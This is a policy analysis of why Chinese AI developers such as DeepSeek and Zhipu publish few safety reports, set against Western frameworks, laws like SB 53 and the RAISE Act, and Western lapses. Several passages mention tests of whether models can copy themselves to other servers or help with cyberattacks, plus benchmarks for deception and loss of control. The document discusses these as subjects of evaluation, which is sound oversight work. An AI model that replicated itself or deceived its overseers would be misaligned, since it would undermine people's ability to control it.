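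Several later articles repeat the claim, but Lee cites the same newspaper story, so these are not independent confirmations. The whole account may depend on one anonymous person. The purpose of the tests is also somewhat uncertain. Chang and Hsiao describe an assessment of risks to "public safety and social stability", which in China could cover much more than models that copy themselves.

The story is still believable. DeepSeek had the staff and computing power for basic tests, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory had just drawn attention to self-replication in its models. If the story is true, at least one leading developer had taken two frontier risks seriously enough by 2025 to test for them. That would be evidence that DeepSeek neither dismissed the risks outright nor lacked the people to study them.

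The story is much weaker evidence of an intention to hide. It supports only the claim that tests took place. To establish intent, one would need to know that DeepSeek had a definite result and that somebody decided against publishing it because of what it showed. Suppose two engineers spend a week asking a model to copy itself to another server. It succeeds twice in 20 attempts, both times with hints, and they write a page about it for their manager, who reads it and goes back to preparing the next release. The result goes unpublished without anyone having tried to hide it. Companies produce a lot of internal work like this, and turning it into something outsiders can rely on takes extra effort that no one may have asked for.

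DeepSeek is more likely to have concealed the result if it was alarming and the company released the model anyway. But a state-backed laboratory had already published its concerns about self-replication in DeepSeek's latest models, and anyone could download those models and repeat the tests, so DeepSeek would have gained little by hiding a similar finding.

DeepSeek's more recent conduct does not suggest a settled policy of hiding bad news. It commissioned an assessment of V4 Pro from Concordia AI, which came out with unflattering results within weeks of a very large funding round, when fear of investors should have been strongest. DeepSeek may have run similar tests first and commissioned the assessment only once it knew the results would be tolerable. Even if it did, it accepted the publication of several results that a nervous company would have preferred to keep private.

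DeepSeek's actions in 2026 can't show why it said nothing in 2025, because the people, the money and the political mood had all changed. But it will probably produce more private test results. In December 2026 it published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three risk tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), and it can't sort them sensibly without testing them.

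The 2025 results would still help explain why DeepSeek didn't publish them. If they were unremarkable, the reason was probably habit or lack of interest. If they showed that a model could copy itself or break into networks unaided, and DeepSeek released that model without a warning, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

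## How old and how firm is the practice of reporting in the West?

In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly tested its models and published no results, but Google, OpenAI and xAI also each released a model without a safety report that year. Cases like these support the argument that the absence of public risk reporting in China needs no special explanation, because it is a practice that only a few Western companies adopted, a few years ago, and they often fail to follow it.

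In late 2025 China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, wrote that many frontier AI companies had abandoned safety commitments made at international summits. The group was attacking China's record in AI governance, so it had no reason to make excuses for Chinese companies. Its article gave no examples, but there are several.

### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

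OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks that year, and Anthropic adopted the first one in September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. When METR first compared these frameworks in August 2024, only those three were available.

The Seoul commitments turned the idea into an international promise. The signatories agreed to assess and manage severe risks, to be accountable for doing so, and to be open with outsiders about how they did it. In particular, each company promised to:

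- set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and explain how it would stay below them;
- stop developing or deploying a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds;
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025;
- tell the public how it was carrying out these promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.

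The Seoul commitments allowed companies to share information they did not publish with trusted bodies, including their own governments. They set no penalties and did not specifically require a system card for every model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and proposals. It places the Seoul commitments among the two with the lightest touch, probably because governments negotiated them with the companies.

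Many companies missed the Paris deadline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, which implies that only about five had one when the year began. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments. If METR's list of 12 published frameworks was complete, at least eight signatories still had not published one in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

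When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was therefore still unusual for an AI company to have published a framework. Three or four companies reported in some detail, but a great many, in every country, did not.

### What the law now requires

Since then, governments have begun to require some of this reporting. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and in July 2025 it published a Code of Practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. The Act is binding even on developers that choose not to sign the code. Its requirements for these developers took effect in August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later.

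Under the code, the developer of a model with systemic risk must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, and publishes summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Europe's rules, like China's, mainly require developers to report to officials, although the European reports cover frontier risks and the Chinese ones mostly content.

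California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) does more for the public. It finds that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. People now use this weakness in voluntary reporting to excuse Chinese companies, but the legislators responded to it by making reports compulsory.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework and follow it. By the day it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information is enough.

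Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also publish a report, but it only has to cover basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and doesn't have to describe any tests.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on 10 November, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

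| Rule | What the public gets | What goes only to officials or other trusted bodies | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (voluntary) | A safety framework and some account of how the company follows it | Details too sensitive to publish | Frameworks due February 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary for managing systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports | Legal duties from August 2025 |
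| California's SB 53 | Large developers' frameworks and, by release day, summaries of their risk assessments and results | Incident reports; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers' frameworks; transparency reports from all frontier developers | Reports of serious incidents, due within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has since gone further by requiring independent audits. It is the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a conservative think tank that supports compulsory transparency as a starting point.

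These laws leave companies a lot of freedom. Under SB 53, each developer decides in its own framework which tests to run and what score is too high, and the state can then hold it to what it wrote. The developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided it describes what it removed and why. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices the state still has to make.

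Legislators got these laws passed partly by asking for little that the leading companies weren't already doing. California's governor vetoed a much tougher bill in 2024. CSIS describes how legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it, while New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. The laws mostly require other large developers to do what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing.

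Some evidence suggests that the laws have already changed what companies write. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its older voluntary policy. The framework's March 2026 version gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as examples of large-scale harm, the same figures California uses to define a catastrophe. It also covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence, the voluntary policy sets no capability thresholds for those risks.

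The legal support could weaken. The Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill in Congress that would override such laws for three years. New York was still preparing to enforce its own law in November. If Congress overrode the state laws, American developers would again report mainly by choice, except where European rules applied.

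### Models released without a report

The three best-known lapses came before any of the American laws took effect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. A short one appeared about three weeks after the release.

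OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 with no plan to publish a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, also without a system card, and safety researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the release. This happens to be the median delay that SemiAnalysis found for Chinese results that came out late.

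If Hendrycks was right, xAI had test results in July and withheld them for weeks, much as DeepSeek reportedly did with its results that year. Few people concluded from this that American companies as a group had a special reason for secrecy, and it is reasonable to be just as cautious when a Chinese company is late to publish.

Google defended itself by calling its model "experimental", and OpenAI by calling its model "not frontier". SB 53 makes this defense harder, because its duties depend mainly on how much computing power was used in training and whether outsiders can use the model. The law exempts models shared mainly for development or evaluation, and Google might have tried to use that exemption. OpenAI has not said how much computing power it used to train GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't tell whether the law would have applied. Grok 4 probably used enough computing power to be covered.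 If it did, and if xAI and its affiliates also exceeded the revenue threshold, a six-week delay would now break the law.

All three cases attracted attention because people expected a report. Google and OpenAI had published safety information about earlier models and had signed the Seoul commitments, so journalists had a standard to hold them to. When StepFun or Baidu releases a model without test results, it is hardly news. Press coverage can therefore make Western companies seem to lapse more often than Chinese ones, when it partly reflects the higher expectations people have of them.

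### Promises that companies have weakened

Anthropic lapsed in a different way, by changing its policy. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for the company's safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors were doing. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and the institute asked Anthropic to reverse it.

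Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the decision, telling *Time* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its rivals carried on. Anthropic later said that it supported the option of a pause, but only a joint one with verifiable terms that included leading companies in several countries, including China.

Other companies have moved in the same direction. According to the institute, OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also retreated. In December 2025 METR counted eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. Among them were these four, which build some of the most capable models.

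This is a serious weakness in Western self-regulation, but it concerns what companies do about a dangerous result rather than whether they publish it. The imaginary company behind E-1 promised stronger safeguards if its model completed 20 hacking tasks. If the company later decided that it could ignore the threshold whenever a competitor did, readers would have less reason to trust it, but they would still learn from its report that E-1 had completed nine tasks.

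Some frameworks gave readers more information in mid-2026 about which dangers the companies look for than they had a year earlier, even though the companies had committed to do less about those dangers. Meta's framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks in December 2025, and the April 2026 version added loss of control. Anthropic's newer policy provides for outside reviews of its risk reports.

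SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework but requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

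Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But if researchers believe they could be fired for speaking frankly with outside evaluators, published reports will become less reliable, because evaluators depend on insiders to tell them what a test left out. The three wrote that they feared the communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

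The dispute is weaker evidence about how much companies publish. It concerns information that employees shared with an evaluator, and it did not lead OpenAI to stop issuing system cards. It also depends on a working relationship between an outside evaluator and a company's safety staff, which is rare at most Chinese developers. DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI is an exception.

### Mistral, a Western company that publishes little

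Mistral is the best evidence that being Western isn't enough to get a company to report. It is based in Paris, where the AI Act applies, and it signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code. But it came last in the Summer 2026 Safety Index and had not published a safety framework.

Several of the explanations offered for Chinese developers' silence have nothing to do with Chinese regulators and also fit Mistral. Its leaders have consistently played down frontier risks, and the Future of Life Institute describes it as the most dismissive of the nine companies. It is much smaller than OpenAI or Google, and its models are behind theirs. Like DeepSeek and Alibaba, it is known for open-weight models.

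Mistral's case also shows the limits of promises and new laws. When the institute collected its evidence in June 2026, Mistral had still not published the framework it promised in Seoul, more than a year after the deadline. European rules had not yet led it to publish one either, although enforcement was still two months away. The European code also lets companies share most of their documents only with the AI Office, so Mistral may well have written a framework without publishing it.

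Companies that don't lead the field have also published frameworks. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, had one by December 2025. So did Magic, a small American start-up that builds coding models, and Naver and G42, which are outside the West. Some of these documents are modest. Cohere's, for example, deals more with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code than with catastrophes. They still show that size and distance from the frontier don't fully explain Mistral's silence, and they make it harder to excuse Chinese companies on those grounds.

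One company can't represent Europe, either. Mistral is the only European developer in the index, and the institute chose it partly to include one from the continent. Its example is enough to disprove the claim that Western developers routinely report, but it is little evidence of how common its behaviour is.

### How much of the gap does this explain?

The argument is most convincing about timing. Before 2023 no company anywhere had a safety framework, and at the start of 2025 only a handful did. The gap between Chinese and American developers could hardly have opened earlier, because Western companies had only just begun to do what Chinese companies are now criticised for not doing. Since the gap is only about three years old, explaining it doesn't require an old or deep difference between Chinese and Western business culture.

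Western companies don't all publish a full report before every release. Google, OpenAI and xAI each failed to do so at least once in 2025. It is more accurate to compare DeepSeek with a mixed group, in which a few companies usually report, some began under legal or public pressure, and others, such as Mistral, mostly don't.

Even by this lower standard, the gap between Western and Chinese developers is large. Google's card was about three weeks late and xAI's was six, whereas about 95% of the Chinese releases in the SemiAnalysis count had no safety disclosure. Small models and variants inflate that figure, but only three of the releases came with tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind routinely produce such tests for their main models, though a card is occasionally late or missing.

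Something other than the youth of the practice must have slowed its spread in China. Between September 2023 and December 2025, frameworks spread from one American company to eleven others in several countries. No Chinese developer had adopted one, even though several were building more capable models than Naver or G42, which had. If newcomers only needed time, companies in different countries should have adopted frameworks at roughly similar rates.

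The argument also does not explain why the first Western companies began reporting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks before any law required them to, and well before the European code existed. They may have acted out of conviction, to influence future regulation, to reassure customers and staff, or because each saw the others doing it. Chinese companies could have had similar motives, but until recently they seldom acted on them.

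From 2026 onwards, starting late is a weaker excuse for Chinese developers. Large developers covered by SB 53 now have a legal reason to publish by release day, and New York will add another in January 2027. If those companies keep publishing and Chinese developers do not, the difference will be due more to who is held accountable for not publishing than to who started first.

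## Is there less pressure on Chinese developers to report?

Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how pressure can produce a report. Google cared what its critics thought, and publishing a card was an easy way to satisfy them.

A developer is much more likely to publish a report if someone it depends on wants one and would be content with it. Without that, even intense pressure can fail to produce a report. Suppose a member of the US Congress wants a Chinese model off American servers because its developer answers to the Chinese state. A careful 100-page system card would not change the politician's mind, and might provide more material for criticizing the developer.

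### Who asks for reports

Lawmakers have put the firmest pressure on Western developers, since California and New York made reporting, once voluntary, a legal duty for the largest of them. Chinese regulators also demand safety assessments but keep the results private. American lawmakers are interested in Chinese models too, but they have directed many of their questions at the companies that use them. In the summer of 2026, the chairs of two House committees asked the delivery company DoorDash for "information and documents" on how it evaluates and deploys Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). Chinese industry experts told the newspaper the request was politically driven.

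The committees also questioned Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the joint report that followed in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee compared Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that America later paid billions to remove. They want the United States to build its own alternative, find out which Chinese models are running in the country and punish developers that copy American models. Alibaba could publish excellent test results without satisfying any of these demands.

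Staff and former staff are a second source of pressure in the West. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with everyone's lives, according to *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* ("AI doom has America in uproar. Why is China so quiet?"), an article by 陈 (2026) for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. The argument spread from social media to the newspapers and then to Congress, where some members called for emergency shutdown mechanisms and others for a pause in work on superintelligence.

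None of this led directly to a system card. The complaints from rival companies' researchers about Grok 4 are a better example of pressure to report, because xAI later published a card. In China, 陈 found few departures like Coxon's and few technical teams willing to tell the public what serious harm their models might do. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to set up and publicise whistleblowing policies. At that point Anthropic had promised to publish its own policy but had not yet done so. The institute also noticed that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks, but someone can warn about AI in general without revealing anything about their employer's models.

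Li Yong, a former investment researcher whom 陈 interviewed, attributes the difference to how officials get information. In the United States, the people who understand the risks best work inside private companies, so officials depend on whistleblowers, journalists, outside testers and courts to learn what the companies would rather not reveal. Chinese officials can get information more directly through the filing system, which may explain why they feel less need for public argument, though the filings contain little about frontier risks.

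Lawsuits have occasionally led developers to admit problems. In a January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT mentions the American couple who sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their teenage son's suicide, and notes that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards could fail in deep conversations. The admission was useful to the public, though it concerned a chatbot's effect on its own users. Lawsuits are a poor way to learn about frontier risks because somebody has to be harmed first.

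Journalists can reach Chinese developers but have less effect on them. DeepSeek did not comment when reporters asked about its unpublished tests in 2025. The Huxiu article shows that the Chinese press can discuss in general terms why the country's companies say so little about the risks of their models. Journalists would put more pressure on a company by asking it on launch day where its test results are.

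There is little evidence in either country about whether investors influence what developers report. Sarah Sun's claim that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money is plausible, but it is one observer's view. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds and state-owned shareholders are helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. These investors have no obvious reason to want test results published.

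### What Chinese companies promised

Campaigners and governments often get companies to make a promise and then hold them to it. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer among the original signatories of the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025) says in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and warns against assuming that those companies stayed away because they weren't interested.

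Seven months later, many of them signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The 17 first signatories included seven of the nine developers in the SemiAnalysis count: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and ByteDance, through its cloud business. Moonshot and StepFun were not among the first signatories. Singer notes that the industry ministry guides the alliance, whose recommendations in 2019 and 2020 contributed to binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to take such a pledge seriously.

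The text resembles the Seoul commitments, sometimes word for word, but it commits signatories to less public disclosure. They promise to disclose how they govern safety, give clear information about a model's abilities, uses and limitations, and inform the public of potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". Unlike the Seoul text, it has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no deadline for publishing a framework.

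A company could arguably keep the promise about risks with one line in its terms of service, such as "E-1 may produce inaccurate or harmful content." The China AI Industry Alliance also asks companies to have experts attack a model before each release or update, but doesn't ask them to publish the findings. Tests of large models are supposed to focus on general reasoning and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could do all of this thoroughly and still be counted by SemiAnalysis as having disclosed nothing.

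In July 2025 CnAISDA, the Chinese network of AI safety institutions, issued an expanded version of the commitments. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, published the full text. The new version added promises to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields, to prevent misuse in high-risk situations, and to cooperate internationally. The transparency clause barely changed, so the new version added no duty to publish test results.

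AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader disputed this in a comment on the article, saying that the document was only a plan for follow-up work and that companies had not yet been asked to sign it. ITHome reports that representatives of CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another institute launched it, and mentions no newly signed companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it was backing away from its earlier promise.

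### Has anyone checked?

Some companies did report on how they were keeping the December 2024 commitments. In July 2025, 18 companies described 43 practices on a public website, according to CAICT, which drafted the commitments. The practices included safety team structures, risk management plans, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The alliance had 22 signatories by January 2026.

These disclosures deserve more credit than foreign critics usually give them, because outsiders can learn something from them about how the companies work. But 43 practices among 18 companies is an average of only 2.4 each, and the document has six commitments. The disclosures also describe procedures rather than results, so a reader may learn that a company has a red team but not what the team found.

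In its advice on how companies should set their own limits, CAICT cited Alibaba as an example of managing risks to personal information, content, model security and intellectual property throughout a product's life. For frontier risks, it cited OpenAI's framework. CAICT is a Chinese state think tank, so it would presumably have cited a comparable document from a Chinese developer if one had been published.

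In January 2026, checking whether the companies' accounts were true was still future work. CAICT suggested that the industry could do this through tests, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties. In February, CAICT gained a more suitable tool, version 2.0 of its safety benchmark. Concordia AI reports that this version added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks. CAICT has also usually anonymised its results, so even a thorough check might not tell the public which company had broken its commitments. Also in February, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments, this one on AI agents.

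Western companies face more public checking. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises the companies had made in 2023, using only what they had disclosed. A company got no credit for good work it had not disclosed, so a scorecard like this can encourage companies to publish.

Even these checks are fairly shallow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) rated the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as substantially implemented, but it relied on the companies' answers to its survey. It could not determine how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs. In October 2025, AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

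### Customers who never sign a contract

Foreign customers look like the most promising source of pressure, because they provide a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue. A bank that buys software normally sends the seller a list of security questions, and a seller that wants the contract answers them. But American companies that use Chinese open-weight models often don't buy them from anyone, so they have no seller to question.

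Airbnb and DoorDash told House investigators that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had not paid any of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses.

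Airbnb depends on Qwen but has almost no leverage over Alibaba. It has no contract to cancel, and Alibaba would not lose any payments if Airbnb switched to another model. Alibaba may value the prestige of having a well-known user, or hope to sell Airbnb cloud services one day, but those are much weaker reasons to spend weeks on a risk report than the prospect of losing a large account.

The reasons companies give for choosing Chinese models don't include risk reports. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the models' popularity to low prices, easy customisation and performance close to that of leading American systems. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, attributes it to permissive licences and aggressive pricing. Some buyers may have asked for test results and accepted a refusal, but many evidently adopted the models without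 published results.

The buyers were not necessarily careless, because at least some of them tested the models themselves: the investigators reviewed companies' internal evaluation records, and DoorDash had an approval process. Such testing is reasonable for a company that wants to know whether its support assistant leaks addresses or gets refunds wrong. The developer's own report would give it only limited help, because the company has customised the model and added its own safeguards.

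Buyers also have little reason to worry about the most serious forms of misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool, running on a DeepSeek model, to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Such an attack harms its victims whether or not they use the model themselves. Airbnb could be satisfied with a model that is also excellent at writing attacks on banks. If customers demanded more, developers would probably publish more reports on privacy, reliability and resistance to hijacking, but not many on biological weapons.

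This could change as Chinese developers try to earn more from their foreign users. The committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Once Airbnb has to sign such an agreement, its lawyers can ask for documents in return. But the negotiation will be private, and a developer might well send its test results to only that customer, under a confidentiality clause.

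### Do foreign laws reach Chinese developers?

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes uploading a model's weights to a public site for download. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

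California's SB 53 contains no exemption for foreign companies either, and releasing weights for others to use or modify counts as deploying a model. Its threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times as high, however, and Chinese developers have been frugal. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to train V3, the model on which it built R1, and 37 billion of the model's parameters were active for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

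6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. The most talked-about Chinese model of early 2025 was therefore probably trained with too little computing power for either law's duties on severe risks to apply automatically. The Commission can still designate a smaller model if it judges the model capable enough. Newer Chinese models may well exceed the European threshold, but it is less likely that many exceed California's.

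SB 53's revenue test also excludes some developers from California's strictest rules. Judging by CAISI's figures, Zhipu's 2025 revenue was only a little over $100 million, well short of the $500 million threshold. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance are far above it, so whether the rules apply to them would depend on how much computing power they use.

A company can also try to avoid a law by not licensing its model where the law applies. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan-Large model, released in November 2024, excludes the European Union, Britain and South Korea. Tencent didn't have to explain this choice, but European regulation is the likely reason. If so, foreign law did influence a Chinese developer, but it led Tencent to restrict who could use the model rather than to publish a risk report.

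European authorities have acted against a Chinese AI developer over privacy. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company argued that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office or California's attorney general has yet pursued a Chinese developer over frontier risks. The AI Office's powers to fine developers of general-purpose models were due to begin only in August 2026, and SB 53 is less than a year old.

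Enforcing these rules against Chinese developers would be difficult. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but it can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in Europe. A fine would be a more credible threat to Alibaba, which sells cloud services there, than to a start-up that only uploads model weights.

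Alibaba, like Mistral, could have complied by reporting to the AI Office without the public knowing. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute urged Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba to consider signing the European code of practice. It gave the same advice to Meta, an American company, so refusing to sign is evidently not unique to Chinese developers.

### Does pressure predict who publishes?

If weak pressure explains the silence, companies that sell abroad, have listed shares or answer outsiders' questions should publish more than the rest.

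The evidence only loosely supports a link between foreign business and reporting. In the SemiAnalysis count, Alibaba, whose models are popular abroad, published results more often than Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, whose AI models mainly serve Chinese users. The start-ups, several of which are best known for models that foreigners download, published even more often. But the start-ups differ from the large companies in many other ways, and all the rates are so low that foreign exposure increased reporting only slightly at most.

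Being publicly listed doesn't seem to make Chinese developers report more. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have been public companies for years and publish very little about the risks of their models. Zhipu listed in January 2026, and five months later it released GLM-5.2 without benchmark results on cyberattacks or misuse.

Replies to the AI Safety Index survey are a more direct test, because the Future of Life Institute asks every company the same questions. The December 2025 results were as follows.

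| Company | Answered the survey | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B |
| OpenAI | Yes | B |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C+ |
| Zhipu | Yes | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | D |
| Meta | No | D |
| DeepSeek | No | D |
| Alibaba | No | D |

The companies that answered the survey did better on the whole, but most of the difference comes from the three leaders, which were already publishing detailed reports. Survey answers also count as evidence for the grades, so a company could raise its grade slightly by replying. Zhipu answered again in the summer of 2026 and still failed risk assessment. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had ignored the survey both times, also failed it.

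Zhipu faces more of these pressures than any other Chinese developer, since it signed the Seoul commitments, sells shares and replies to surveys. It responds when outsiders approach it. The Future of Life Institute credits it with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored, and Zhipu told the institute it was working on a plan for existential risks. But by June 2026 it still hadn't published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. Its leaders may also have accepted this scrutiny because they already cared about the risks, in which case the pressure explains less of its behavior than it seems to.

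The best evidence for this explanation comes from inside China. When CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, asked companies to show how they were keeping the alliance's commitments, 18 of them did so within seven months of the first signatures. The Future of Life Institute has no power over Chinese companies, and only one of the three Chinese companies it surveyed replied. Chinese developers seem able to produce public documents for an organisation that matters to them. They described their procedures because CAICT asked about them, but no organisation of similar standing appears to have asked them to publish what a named model could help a hacker do.

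DeepSeek fits this pattern less well. It has no listed shares, it ignored the survey twice, and American companies can use its models without paying it. Yet in 2026 it paid Concordia AI to test V4 Pro for frontier risks and let Concordia publish the results.

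## Why have some Chinese developers begun to publish?

DeepSeek broke with its own habit and the industry's when it paid for a public assessment of V4 Pro. Because exceptions like this can be dated, they can be used to test the explanations in a way that years without publication can't. A change shortly before a company began to publish may have caused it to start, but a factor that had stayed the same for years probably didn't.

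### Zhipu's yearly results

In the SemiAnalysis count, Zhipu is the only one of the nine developers with a published safety result for every year since 2022. Its early tests were modest. The 2022 paper on GLM-130B, a language model Zhipu built with Tsinghua University, measured bias and toxic output in an appendix. A 2024 paper on the GLM-4 models gave scores on SafetyBench, a Tsinghua-led set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensive language, privacy and illegal activity.

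This record most likely began with academic habit. Zhipu had come out of a university laboratory, and it presented GLM-130B at a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. Habit is only part of the answer, because large companies such as Alibaba also send papers to these conferences. Outside pressure can't explain how the record began, since in 2022 the Seoul commitments were two years away, China had not yet issued its rules on generative AI services, and Zhipu had no public shareholders.

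Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 without benchmark results on cyberattacks or misuse. Within three months it released GLM-5.3 in stages, with a launch note that came closer to a proper assessment of frontier risks than anything else in the count. Zhipu is unlikely to have recruited and trained a team of specialists in one summer, so it probably already had enough people to run at least basic tests on GLM-5.2.

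Between the two releases, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, Tang Jie's letter about AI risks appeared the same month, and the European Union gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. CAISI's report suggests the most specific motive. A developer that expects a foreign government to test its next model within weeks may prefer to publish its own account first. But the dates are too close together to separate the causes, and Zhipu may simply have been more worried about GLM-5.3 because it was a stronger model.

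### What DeepSeek added to its paper for *Nature*

DeepSeek's original paper on R1, from January 2025, had no section on safety tests. The version that *Nature* published that September did, because the journal's reviewers had pointed out the lack of information about such tests, according to *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), *Nature*'s editorial on the paper. For example, DeepSeek had not estimated how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. Its researchers responded by describing how they had evaluated R1's safety and how it compared with rival models.

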